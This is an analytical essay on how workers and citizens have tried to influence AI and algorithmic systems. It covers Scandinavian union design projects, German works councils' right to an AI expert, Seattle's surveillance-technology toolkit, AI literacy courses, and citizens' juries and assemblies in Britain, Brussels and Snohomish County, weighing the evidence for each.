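Kraft and Bansler concluded in 1992 that the collective resource approach had not greatly affected daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. They relied mainly on Danish research. In those studies, local unions lacked the time and knowledge the strategy required, and often depended on one or two enthusiasts. Employees usually became involved after managers had made the important decisions. In one set of four case studies, local unions mostly tried to stop or delay new technology because they were unprepared to influence it.

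The two authors also blamed the Scandinavian system of industrial relations. The Danish cooperation agreement required employers to tell employees about planned changes and hear their response, but gave employees no veto. Unions could not strike while a collective agreement was in force. National union leaders had built close relationships with employers over decades and did not want local activists to endanger those relationships.

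The Danish computer scientist Morten Kyng, a pioneer of the approach, defended it in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (Kyng, 1994). His critics replied in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (Bansler and Kraft, 1994). By their account, Kyng insisted that the researchers had always understood these limits. As proof, he quoted an admission, in a 1987 text he had co-written, that a local union cannot really compete with management's resources. Bansler and Kraft called this a ritual disclaimer because it came just after a description of the strategy as "workable and most useful".

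They did concede that governments had paid for the early projects, not the national unions and federations, as their first article had said. This weakens their claim that the federations cut off funding after coming to see the approach as a threat. They also accepted that Kyng and his colleagues had influenced Scandinavian unions. Their remaining complaint was that later projects had turned from workers' power to design methods but still called the result workplace democracy. They argued that better tools are worth having but don't settle how fast people must work or who keeps a job.

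The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The early projects clearly helped to win new rights, at least in Norway, but such rights can exist for years without changing much in an ordinary workplace. Findings from Denmark may also not apply to Norway, where workers had a legal right to take part in design. In either country, case studies can show that local unions struggled, but not whether work would have been worse without the agreements, so the effect of these rights and agreements on people's working lives remains largely unknown.

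Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that the first project achieved more than its successors because the metalworkers studied their own factories while their national union negotiated general rules, and each effort supported the other. Later projects concentrated on good design in a single setting. UTOPIA's graphic workers had a carefully tested design but could not make a newspaper reorganise its work around it.

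### The German right to an expert

German employees can elect a works council, legally separate from the unions, to represent them in dealings with their employer. Some of its powers are much stronger than the Danish right to be heard. For example, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. But a council will find it hard to know what to ask for if it doesn't understand the system.

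The Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 addressed this problem. Councils could already bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but only where this was necessary for their work. Under the Act, an expert counts as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job. Teaching material from Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes this as an irrebuttable presumption, so the employer cannot defeat it by showing that the council could have managed alone. On other subjects, the council must first use the sources of information inside the company.

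The council still has to agree the details with the employer, such as who the expert will be and what the work will cost. A reluctant employer can therefore cause delay, although the council can go to a labour court. The bill (Bundesrat, 2021), which later became law, also clarified that councils' existing rights to information and consultation over the planning of work apply to AI. The EU's AI Act separately requires employers to tell workers about some AI systems.

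In a hypothetical call centre with 200 employees, managers want software to score every call for friendliness. Each month the 20 employees with the lowest scores would have to meet their manager. The works council's expert asks for the results of a trial and finds that 12 of the 20 lowest scorers handle complaints, although only 20 of the 200 employees do that job. The software is probably marking people down for talking to angry customers. The council can refuse its agreement unless the managers drop the meetings or compare complaint handlers only with each other. Employees at a workshop might have found the same flaw, but the managers could have gone ahead anyway.

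Employers' groups objected to the new rule. The BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, argued that companies already spent enormous effort negotiating over such technology, often only to agree that nobody would evaluate data on employees' performance, and that unconditional access to experts would add to the cost. Handelsverband Bayern (2021), which represents retailers in Bavaria, complained that the new rights over AI created legal uncertainty. The complaint has merit because the Act does not define AI, and an employer and a council may disagree about whether a scheduling program counts as AI.

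### What works councils have done with it

Works councils now have many more occasions to use the right than in 2021. Gerst (2026), in *KI und Macht*, reports that a February 2025 survey of works councils by the metalworkers' union IG Metall found AI in use at 27% of workplaces. He also cites research from the same year in which 62% of employees used AI. Large workplaces may explain part of the gap, but many people probably also use chatbots their employer never formally introduced. A works council may not hear about these in time to ask for an expert.

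Formal introductions of AI were less common. Böckler Impuls (2026), a newsletter from a foundation close to the unions, describes surveys of about 3,700 workplaces with elected employee representatives in 2023 and again in 2025. About a tenth of the private companies and a slightly smaller share of public employers introduced AI in that period. The researchers also asked how AI had affected people's workload, but because the question was about AI itself, the answers can't show whether an expert's advice made any difference.

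There don't seem to be any published figures on how often works councils have called in an AI expert under the Act. Councils' experience of AI projects varies widely. In some companies, managers routinely involve the council when they introduce new technology. In others they do not, and the two sides argue about how long a trial may last, what happens to employees' data and whether to bring in outside experts. The legal presumption therefore does not seem to have ended arguments about experts.

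*Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* ("Two worlds of AI at work"), a survey of 385 managers and 224 works councils in sectors that use AI heavily, had already found a division of this kind. If councils mostly get experts where managers already cooperate, any good results there may be due more to the managers than to the Act.

A works council can put an expert's advice into effect through a works agreement, a binding contract with the employer. Only a fraction of companies have workplace rules on AI, according to *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, a model agreement with commentary from the HUMAINE research project in Bochum. The document suggests wording and describes how Deutsche Telekom regulates AI through continuing dialogue. A model agreement could help small councils without their own specialist, but they would still need to find out what their employer's system does.

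So far, the evidence from Germany is mainly about legal rights and the spread of AI. It does not show that experts have led companies to redesign or abandon AI systems, or that employees are better off. The Bundesrat (2025) called the 2021 Act only a first step and said that the law no longer gives works councils enough influence over major business decisions.

Better evidence may come from the official evaluation of the Act, which IAW's *Evaluation of the Works Council Modernisation Act (BRModG)* describes as a study of how companies apply the law and what effects it has. To isolate the effect of experts, the evaluators would need to compare councils that used one with similar councils that did not, and look at the systems and working conditions as well as the agreements. Even a very favourable result would cover only employees. The software at the imaginary call centre also analyses the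 voices of customers, who have no seat on the works council.

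## Courses and toolkits that teach people to question algorithms

Like the customers of that call centre, most people affected by a public agency's software have no council to hire an expert for them, so they have to learn enough to question the agency themselves. Two projects in the United States tried to teach them. In Seattle, researchers and civil rights groups made the *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit*, a set of printed guides for questioning a particular technology. In New York, a university team wrote *We Are AI*, a short public course about AI in general.

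### Seattle's law on surveillance technology

Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017) replaced the city's earlier rules on surveillance technology with stronger ones, after a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington. The city must publish a list of its surveillance technologies and write an impact report on each. Residents can comment, including at public events, and a working group of community representatives assesses the likely effects on race and social justice. The city council then votes on whether to approve the technology. The trade magazine Government Technology reported that 29 technologies needed approval, most of them used by the police, and that each report took six to seven months.

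In *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) recall from earlier research that the city staff who carried out the law did not consider any of the listed technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning. A police number-plate reader, for example, uses software to identify the letters and digits and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles. Some readers can't tell which state issued a plate, so they can confuse a driver from Arizona with one from Pennsylvania. Staff who thought of the reader as just a camera concentrated on privacy and had little reason to ask how often it was wrong.

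### How advocates changed the toolkit

In January 2019 the researchers planned a tool for policymakers, with a checklist of warning signs. Their main partner, the ACLU of Washington, persuaded them to write for community organisers and activists instead. Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, and the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations also joined the work. The researchers had planned to consult panels near the end, but these partners wanted a say throughout the project.

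In June the team chose to focus on the period when residents can comment on a technology. In July the partners asked for less technical language, so the team cut explanations of machine learning and added questions about how people use a system, such as whether its operators learn how accurate it is. In August the team paid three panels to criticise a draft. The panellists were activists for racial justice, immigrants' rights and people who had been in prison, and they got the team to shorten the toolkit and say more about harm. The data scientists who advised the project wanted fuller descriptions of the algorithms, but the community partners found such descriptions overwhelming.

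An early version of the toolkit also included an online demonstration of face recognition, which compared photographs of celebrities and produced different similarity scores for lighter and darker skin. The team worried that users would think the goal was more accurate face recognition, when an accurate system can make surveillance worse, and the finished toolkit omits the demonstration. *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* (Katell et al., 2020) concludes more broadly that talk of bias makes better data look like the solution and can hide the question of whether to use a technology at all.

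### What the toolkit contains

The ACLU of Washington published the toolkit in May 2020. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes its four parts.

A flowchart of yes-or-no questions helps people work out whether a technology is an automated decision system. The questions include whether the technology helps people make predictions or suggestions, and whether it draws on other records. A user who answers them for a number-plate reader will probably conclude that it is such a system and not just a camera. The definition is deliberately loose, so even some uses of a spreadsheet can count.

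A worksheet has spaces for what the vendor, the agency and other sources say about a system, so users can compare the system's intended purpose with its possible misuses. A system map shows how developers, agencies, databases and residents are connected.

The fourth part is a questionnaire for officials and vendors. The partners wanted hard questions that an official could answer, because they were seeking information and didn't want to embarrass anyone. The team also dropped the idea of a checklist that would rate each system as low, medium or high risk. Instead, residents would hear the answers and decide for themselves whether to accept the system, ask for changes or oppose it.

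A month after publication, the ACLU tried out the toolkit with members of local civil rights groups who had not seen it before. The online session lasted an hour, with less than a minute's introduction to each part. The members applied the toolkit to a face-recognition app, a Covid contact-tracing app and software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Most found the questionnaire very useful, and some were surprised by how many technologies the flowchart covered. Two people who were campaigning on state laws said the toolkit would inform their work.

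This is modest evidence that the participants changed. Nobody tested whether they asked better questions with the toolkit than without it, and people may be polite about a free resource when its makers are in the meeting. Krafft and colleagues don't report that the toolkit led an agency to redesign a system or anyone to change a decision.

### What Seattle decided

Seattle has often overruled the residents whom its surveillance law invites to comment. South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) quotes Cynthia Spiess, a security researcher who had submitted comments for years. According to Spiess, the city's chief technology officer left all of the working group's recommendations out of a letter to the council, on the grounds that police policy or the impact reports already dealt with them. The council approved the final reports in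 all five groups of technologies listed in the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*.

In October 2024 the council approved street cameras and software for a police "real-time crime center". The Urbanist reported that most of the working group opposed even a trial. A year later the council approved an expansion, which Mayor Katie Wilson then paused. New York University's Policing Project audited the centre. The auditors found weaknesses in privacy, data retention and oversight but took no position on whether it should expand (KIRO 7, 2026, *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center*). On 10 November 2026 Wilson announced that the expansion would go ahead with a handful of the audit's requirements (Barnett, 2026, *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*). Civil rights groups called this a betrayal of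 her campaign promises (Sundberg, 2026, *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*).

Residents may have used the toolkit to write excellent comments that the council then voted against, so none of this proves that the toolkit failed. In Arnstein's terms, the law guarantees only consultation. The auditors got some conditions accepted, but unlike most of the working group, they were not trying to stop the cameras.

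Organisers in Austin, Texas, claim more influence for a similar effort. In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe five meetings at which about 409 residents discussed how to oversee AI. They say the resulting briefs directly informed recommendations for the city's AI policy. They give no example of a recommendation that the residents changed, and a city can ignore recommendations.

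### A course in five meetings

*We Are AI* is a course for people who may never deal with a city council. New York University began developing it in 2021 with the Queens Public Library and P2PU, an open-education charity (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, *We Are AI*, 2025). It requires no mathematics or programming and has no homework.

The course uses *learning circles*, small groups of volunteers who learn together without a teacher. A facilitator organises the meetings but needn't be an expert, and participants can later lead their own groups. The group meets five times, for 90 minutes each time. Each meeting includes a warm-up, a video of about ten minutes and discussion in pairs or small groups, and there is an accompanying comic book.

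In the first meeting, participants write down a recipe for chicken noodle soup and argue about whose is best. They find that the answer depends on whether they care most about taste, effort or nutrition, and on who is eating. The same is true of an algorithm, since somebody has to choose what counts as a good result. The second meeting covers how computers learn from data, with examples such as detecting credit-card fraud. In the third, participants discuss the ethics of self-driving cars. In the fourth, they try a simulated hiring system that discriminates heavily, and look for the sources of its bias. The last meeting is about a fictional child-protection agency that uses software to estimate the risk to children.

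In 2023 the university ran the course for librarians and other staff, in New York in the summer and then online for its Abu Dhabi campus in the autumn. Two librarians from the summer group led the autumn course. Participants rated their understanding of AI out of ten before and after the course.

| | Summer 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 15 | 26 |
| Completed the first survey | 13 | 21 |
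| Completed both surveys | 12 | 18 |
| Average self-rating before | 4.08 | 4.19 |
| Average self-rating after | 6.33 | 5.89 |

Stoyanovich and colleagues give completion rates of 92.3% and 85.7%, but these leave out everyone who skipped the first survey. Of everyone enrolled, 80% completed both surveys in the summer and 69% in the autumn. People who disliked the course may have been less likely to fill in the second survey, which would make the later averages look better.

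The study also had no control group, so nobody can tell how much the ratings would have risen without the course. ChatGPT was in the news throughout 2023, and librarians interested enough to volunteer were probably reading about it. Some may also have wanted to report progress after spending seven and a half hours with helpful colleagues. The university could have partly accounted for the outside reading by giving the same two surveys to librarians on a waiting list.

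The course offers evidence of only one of the four kinds of change, change in the participants, and that evidence is self-reported. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. Several planned to learn more or share less personal data, and some asked for "concrete" things they could do to improve how society uses AI. In response, Stoyanovich and colleagues propose another module on how ordinary citizens can get involved.

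### Feeling informed and being informed

Learning can also make people less confident. In an early workshop for *PatchLens*, a tool that shows non-experts how a language model produces text, thirteen philosophy students looked inside a model for the first time. Those who had been most confident beforehand became less sure that they could explain how such models work. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) think these students had realised how much they did not know. A course that helps students see the gaps in their knowledge could therefore lower their self-ratings.

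PatchLens shows which words a model's internal state is closest to at each stage of processing. Users can also copy part of that state from one sentence to another. If they copy it from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model may place the Colosseum in Paris.

Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an established tool that teaches how the parts of a language model fit together. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated their own understanding out of five. The 32 PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average (57%), compared with 8.66 (67%) for the 29 Transformer Explainer users. But the PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 against 3.30. From the self-ratings alone, the researchers might have thought PatchLens taught slightly more.

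Both differences could be due to chance. The test results are compatible with anything from a lead of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer to a lead of 0.34 for PatchLens. In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52, but they had just taken the test, which may have helped them judge themselves accurately.

Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than the before-and-after surveys of *We Are AI*. But without a test beforehand or a group that used neither tool, it can't show how much anyone learned. Lincroft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhao and others in which scores on language models fell in every group. Because one of those groups had no tutorial, readers had reason not to blame the tutorials for the drop.

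In *Fluency Without Evidence*, Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed students in two graduate research methods courses, with no control group. The students used a chatbot meant to question their reasoning, not supply answers. Twenty agreed to join the study. Among the 18 who completed both surveys, average self-rated AI literacy rose from 204.00 to 228.72 points. Eleven students also answered three factual questions before and after the course, and their results showed no statistically reliable change.

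Zahra and colleagues suggest that the students may have gained confidence without gaining ability, but their evidence for this is weak. Correct answers rose from 27 to 31 out of a possible 33, and with so few students and questions, the study could have detected only a large improvement. The questions were also about data analysis, whereas the self-ratings were about AI, so students could have learned a lot about AI without doing better on the questions.

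The students' conversations with the chatbot are more useful than a survey of their confidence because transcripts, unlike such surveys, give some evidence of what people do with their knowledge. The designers wanted students to state their own position before the chatbot responded. Only about a quarter of all student messages explicitly did so, but this understates how many students followed the instruction, since they had to do it only at the start.

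### Questioning one system

General AI literacy is knowledge that applies to many systems, such as how a model learns from data or why it can be confident and wrong. To question a particular system, people also need to know what it does in their own city, who decides about it, which documents to ask for and when they can still object. A resident could get full marks on the PatchLens test and still not know what to ask about a number-plate reader. The Norwegian metalworkers gained this local knowledge by studying the systems in their own factories. Katell et al. found that community groups got the most value from local materials, even though these are harder to reuse elsewhere.

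ACLU's *Algorithmic Accountability Resource for Civil Rights Advocates* (2023) advises people who hear that a tool is "highly accurate" to ask how the agency measured accuracy and why it chose that measure. Suppose a city's number-plate readers scan 100,000 cars a day, 50 of them stolen. The readers catch all 50 but wrongly flag one in every thousand other cars. The vendor can truthfully call the system 99.9% accurate. But it produces about 100 false alerts a day and only 50 correct ones, so about two out of three drivers whom the police stop because of an alert are not driving stolen cars.

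A trained resident could put the following five questions to an agency. Several are adapted from the Seattle questionnaire.

| Question | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| What decision will this system affect, and could you make it without the system? | The exact decision, the alternatives the agency considered and its reasons for rejecting them |
| Who has tested the system apart from the manufacturer, and how well does it work here? | The tester's name, results from a local trial, and the numbers of false alerts and missed cases |
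| Which people does it flag most often, rightly or wrongly? | Figures by district and social group, the source of the data, and a check for past discrimination such as racial profiling |
| How do staff notice a mistake, and how can someone get it corrected? | The training staff receive, what they must check before acting, how often they overrule the system, and an office that handles complaints by a fixed deadline |
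| Who outside the agency checks how you use it, and what would make you stop? | An independent body with access to the records, limits on keeping and reusing data, and a result that would lead the agency to suspend the system |

The third question covers correct results because an accurate system can still be unfair. For example, a license plate reader that perfectly identifies cars with unpaid parking fines will mostly find people who couldn't afford to pay them.

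Public bodies can answer questions like these. The ACLU of Washington gives the example of the state's sentencing grid, a set of rules that judges may apply with a spreadsheet. State bodies publish how the grid works and report on whether it leads to racially unequal sentences. Residents who think the grid is unjust can see what they object to and lobby for changes. If an agency cannot answer, residents learn that it is asking them to accept a system it doesn't understand.

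Questions at the comment stage still come late, because the department has already chosen the technology. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) recommends talking to the people a system is likely to affect while the project is still an idea. It is for organisations without large technical teams and treats these conversations as a way to assess a system's effects. Residents can then influence which problem the organisation tries to solve, but only if it invites them.

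Organisers could test this kind of training more directly than anyone has tested the Seattle toolkit. They might teach a randomly chosen half of 60 residents to use the questionnaire, then give all 60 the same impact report with six important facts missing. If the trained residents noticed four gaps on average and the others noticed two, the training would have improved their ability to question that system. The organisers could then send the residents' questions to the agency and see how many it answered.

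## Citizens' juries on decisions made with AI

Sixty residents trained to question an agency still have no part in its decision. In a *citizens' jury*, an organiser brings a small group together for several days, pays its members, lets them question witnesses and asks them to answer a policy question. In its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, credits the idea to Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center, an American civic organisation. Crosby came up with it in 1971.

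### How a jury works

Organisers usually choose the members by *stratified lottery*. They invite many people, often by post, and sort those who reply by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and education. A computer then draws names at random within these groups until the jury resembles the population. For example, if 28% of adults are 60 or older, a jury of 18 should have five members in that age group.

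The members first learn about the subject from written briefings and witnesses. Some witnesses give a neutral account and others argue for one side. Facilitators then lead discussions in small groups, so that a few confident speakers don't take over. Finally, the members agree or vote on recommendations and explain their reasons in a report. The organiser may also ask an independent panel to check the briefings and witnesses for bias.

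Juries are most useful when values conflict. For example, a jury can consider how many misread X-rays people should tolerate in return for a faster result, though it has nothing to add on how often a program misreads them.

### Accuracy or an explanation

In February 2019 the ICO and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two juries of 18 people each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. The jurors had to say whether decisions made by AI systems should come with an explanation even if this makes the decisions less accurate (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

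The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, rather than sending invitations to random addresses. They chose 36 of the 451 applicants to roughly match England's population, including in how comfortable people were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for five days.

On the first two days, one witness explained the trade-off, another explained the law, a third argued for accuracy and a fourth for explanations. The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution. For each use they chose between three imaginary systems.

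| Use of AI | System A (right 75% of the time, explains itself fully) | System B (right 85% of the time, explains itself in part) | System C (right 95% of the time, never explains itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

System A would misdiagnose 20 more of every 100 stroke patients than system C. Most jurors thought that a correct diagnosis mattered most and that someone could explain it later. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, saying that winners need to know they have won but not the order in which the balls came out.

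The jurors doubted that any vacancy has a single best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them in shortlisting. They also thought an explanation would help rejected applicants do better next time. In the criminal justice case, many distrusted the data and wanted people to be able to challenge a biased decision. Not all jurors drew this distinction between medicine and the other cases. One warned that the kidney data would favour people already in good health, and some hoped AI would correct the biases of human recruiters and police officers.

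No votes on these choices from before the hearings have been published, so it is unclear how many jurors changed their minds. When they applied, 23 of the 36 said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved. That question did not mention medicine or explanations, so their later support for system C in medicine does not necessarily mean they changed their minds.

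The two juries voted similarly except on job applications. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while Manchester's votes split equally between the three systems. Both juries heard the same evidence, so a single jury's verdict can depend partly on who serves on it.

The choice of witnesses may also partly explain the contrast between medicine and the other uses. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or anyone the police had arrested. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes.

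Some experts also think the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is false, because simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones and there are ways to explain complex ones. The ICO accepts that the juries may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about robustness, which is how well a system performs in unfamiliar conditions. A system that is 95% accurate in one hospital may be less accurate in another with older patients, and doctors may take longer to notice if the system never explains its results.

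Surveys are a much cheaper way to ask people about this trade-off. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants read short definitions and moved a slider between accuracy and explainability for several uses of AI. They mostly put accuracy first. The juries' advantage was that they gave reasons for their choices. A regulator that knows why people want an explanation when a job application is rejected can apply the same reasoning to a rejected loan application.

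### What the regulator took from the juries

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, were already writing guidance on explaining AI decisions. After the juries and three discussions with people from industry, the ICO concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every decision. It suggested that organisations consider how urgent a decision is, whether people can change the facts behind it and how much room the decision leaves for bias. These points closely follow the jurors' reasons.

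Some jurors said that patients might not understand an explanation. The ICO suggested that these patients might still want other information, such as whether anyone had checked the system's safety. This is a sensible interpretation of the comments, but the jurors did not make the point themselves.

Van der Veer and colleagues say that the findings informed the final guidance, which tells organisations to take account of context. Two of the paper's authors worked for the ICO, so they were well placed to know this but also had some interest in saying it. The ICO describes the guidance in *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* as good practice and not a statutory code, so companies do not have to follow it.

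Related juries have had a similar influence. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that an advisory board for the Summary Care Record, an NHS patient record, used the jurors' findings to recommend changes to how the service communicates with the public. In Greater Manchester, the findings also informed campaigns to build trust in data sharing. An agency can therefore use a jury to improve its publicity without changing what it does with the data.

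### Sharing out electricity in Brussels

The British juries compared systems that someone else had described, whereas a jury in Brussels helped set the rules for a system that did not exist yet. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describe the Brussels jury in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. In their project's imagined future, the city sometimes has too little electricity and an AI system decides which households get it.

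They based the discussions on *guidance ethics*, a Dutch method for deciding how to introduce a technology into society responsibly. Participants first learn how the technology would work, then identify the people it would affect, the likely effects and the values at stake. They then propose ways to protect those values through design, rules or how people use the system. The method excludes the question of whether anyone should use the technology at all.

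Because the jurors had no real system to examine, the researchers asked them to write stories imagining one. Each story could be hopeful or bleak, but it had to be no longer than 15 lines and include a time, a place, characters and a plot. The image generator DALL-E then illustrated the stories. The stories encouraged the jurors to think about how a power cut would affect people whose homes and needs differed from their own.

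In another exercise, the jurors had to choose which of two fictional households would keep its electricity. The discussion became emotional, and they appealed to solidarity and to the needs of vulnerable people. They also saw that a system forced to make such choices would miss important details. The researchers got the impression that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for AI to settle.

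The jury ranked households by priority and wrote seven principles. Under these principles, the system would meet everyone's basic needs, favour disadvantaged people, and never cut off a home without checking the situation there. It would also exclude discriminatory data, collect as little data as possible, let people inspect its algorithms in plain language, and take account of objections.

These are good principles, but Pop Stefanija and Heyman point out that the principles closely resemble the lists experts write. The jurors often asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, but the researchers couldn't answer because nobody had designed it. Without those details, it is hard to be more specific than "avoid bias". The only expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The organisers left out people from local energy-sharing groups, partly for practical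 reasons and partly because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

The researchers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should share out electricity at all. One juror complained afterwards that this biased the whole process. A group free to ask might have preferred a simple rule that an electricity company could apply without AI, such as giving every home enough power for a fridge and a few lights, with more for anyone who relies on medical equipment.

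### A county assembly in Washington State

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents, according to the public-management writers Barrett and Greene. Journalists had found that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* reports that the county council voted 3–1 to hold a *civic assembly*, in effect a large citizens' jury, on how the county should use AI.

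Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and drew a representative group by lottery. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, 40 residents began work in early May 2026. Later reports, including Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, give the number as 29, so about a quarter may have dropped out. The assembly met for about 40 hours over three weekends.

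KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the panel's members received $500 each and free childcare. They heard from specialists in law, technology and government, and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including number-plate readers and Cora, a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member wondered aloud why they were there if the county was already using these tools. Members also role-played scenes such as a heart-attack emergency in which the caller could not make an automated phone system understand.

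The members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations. Under these, humans would always make the final decision, staff would say when they had used AI to answer an email, and residents could take legal action if the county leaked their data. A new oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees would sort AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them.

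A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job got 79% of the vote, just short of the 80% it needed. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour, and one more vote would have carried it. With such a high threshold, the council can see which ideas have very wide support, but six people can block a proposal that the other 23 want. The final report still listed the proposals that won between 50% and 80% as having broad support.

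The assembly presented its report to the council on 8 July. The following week, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council had recognised the work. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jared Mead, a councillor who supported the assembly, said that the council probably couldn't adopt all the recommendations but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away.

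The council does not seem to have put any of the assembly's recommendations into law yet. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of a November online event about the assembly at which Mead and another councillor were due to speak, mentions no recommendation that the county has adopted. It is too early to say that the assembly failed, because by November the council had had the report for less than four months, a short time for writing new rules.

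### Should a lottery choose the members?

A lottery gives everyone a similar chance of selection, so it can leave out people with something at stake, who should have a say under the all-affected principle. The Brussels organisers selected 20 people, but only 14 came to the first session and nine to the last. If one Brussels resident in 100 relied on medical equipment at home, a random group of 20 would have an 82% chance of including none of them, and a random group of nine would have a 91% chance.

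Lotteries also draw only from people willing to take part. The Brussels jurors came from a pool of about 100 who had responded to online and street campaigns, and some said they were already interested in AI or civic projects. People who work at weekends or distrust the authorities may never enter the draw, and matching the jury to the census by age and education does not correct for their absence.

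Defenders of lotteries reply that other methods of consultation are usually less representative. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish County, used to collect public comments for a nearby city. He told KNKX that older, retired homeowners were often overrepresented, while younger working families were missing. Several members of the assembly had never taken part in local government.

People with little at stake may also judge more fairly between groups with a lot at stake. If Brussels consulted only patients with equipment at home and bakers with full freezers, each group would have a reason to put itself first. A court keeps the victim's relatives off the jury for a similar reason, but lets them give evidence.

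This reply works only if the people most affected appear as witnesses, as the kidney patient did in Britain. For many AI systems, it would be better to let these people meet before the jury does, decide what it must consider and choose some of the witnesses. The lottery is easier to defend in Snohomish County, where the question was about county services in general and nearly every resident uses some of them.

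### Who sets the question?

In all three cases the organisers chose the question, which limited what the members could achieve. The British jurors could not ask for a system that was both accurate and well explained. In Snohomish County, Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, complained that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres.

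The organisers had reasons for this. The ICO wanted to learn how much people valued explanations, and jurors would have chosen a perfect system if offered one. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, said the assembly had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. A county council can decide whether its staff use a chatbot but has much less influence over how technology companies power their data centres. Without a fixed question, the group might have spent three weekends on proposals the council had no power to adopt.

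These reasons support limiting the subject more than they support barring members from rejecting the technology. A county or city can decide whether to use AI for a public service. The Snohomish members could recommend against particular uses, which gave them more freedom than the Brussels jury had. Rhodes and a few others also wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to add as an appendix. Organisers could set aside the first day for members to challenge the question and propose changes to it.

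### Getting institutions to act

Critics often say that officials disregard what citizens' assemblies recommend. Some Snohomish members worried about this before they went home. The criticism applies even more strongly to proposals for global assemblies on AI, since there is no world government to receive their advice.

These cases offer evidence of only one of the four kinds of change, which is change in the participants. A Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center that they had known nothing about AI and now felt "like quite an expert", although that feeling is weak evidence of knowledge. Two Snohomish members gave more specific examples. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, arrived hoping to help the county get the most out of AI and began to think about its social effects. Hillary Moralez had wanted to stop the county using AI altogether but came to see that it could help with translation.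 Both were speaking to a reporter, and nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of the whole group.

The juries influenced the ICO's guidance, but there is no sign so far that any of the three projects led an organisation to change, restrict or abandon an AI system, or improved anyone's life. The Brussels jury had little chance of doing either because the system it considered was imaginary.

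Supporters reply that the result depends on how closely the institution is involved. The ICO commissioned its juries when it had guidance to write, so it could use their answers immediately. An evaluation of another assembly on AI by the Civic Data Cooperative (2025) found that involving organisations throughout made them willing to sign the resulting charter. Signing a charter is easy, however, and organisations that agreed to take part may have been sympathetic from the start.

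In Snohomish County, by contrast, no county employees spoke to the assembly. A county spokeswoman said this protected the assembly's independence. It also meant that members wrote rules for Cora and the number-plate readers without questioning the staff who use them. The staff could have given evidence and then left the room, as witnesses do in court.

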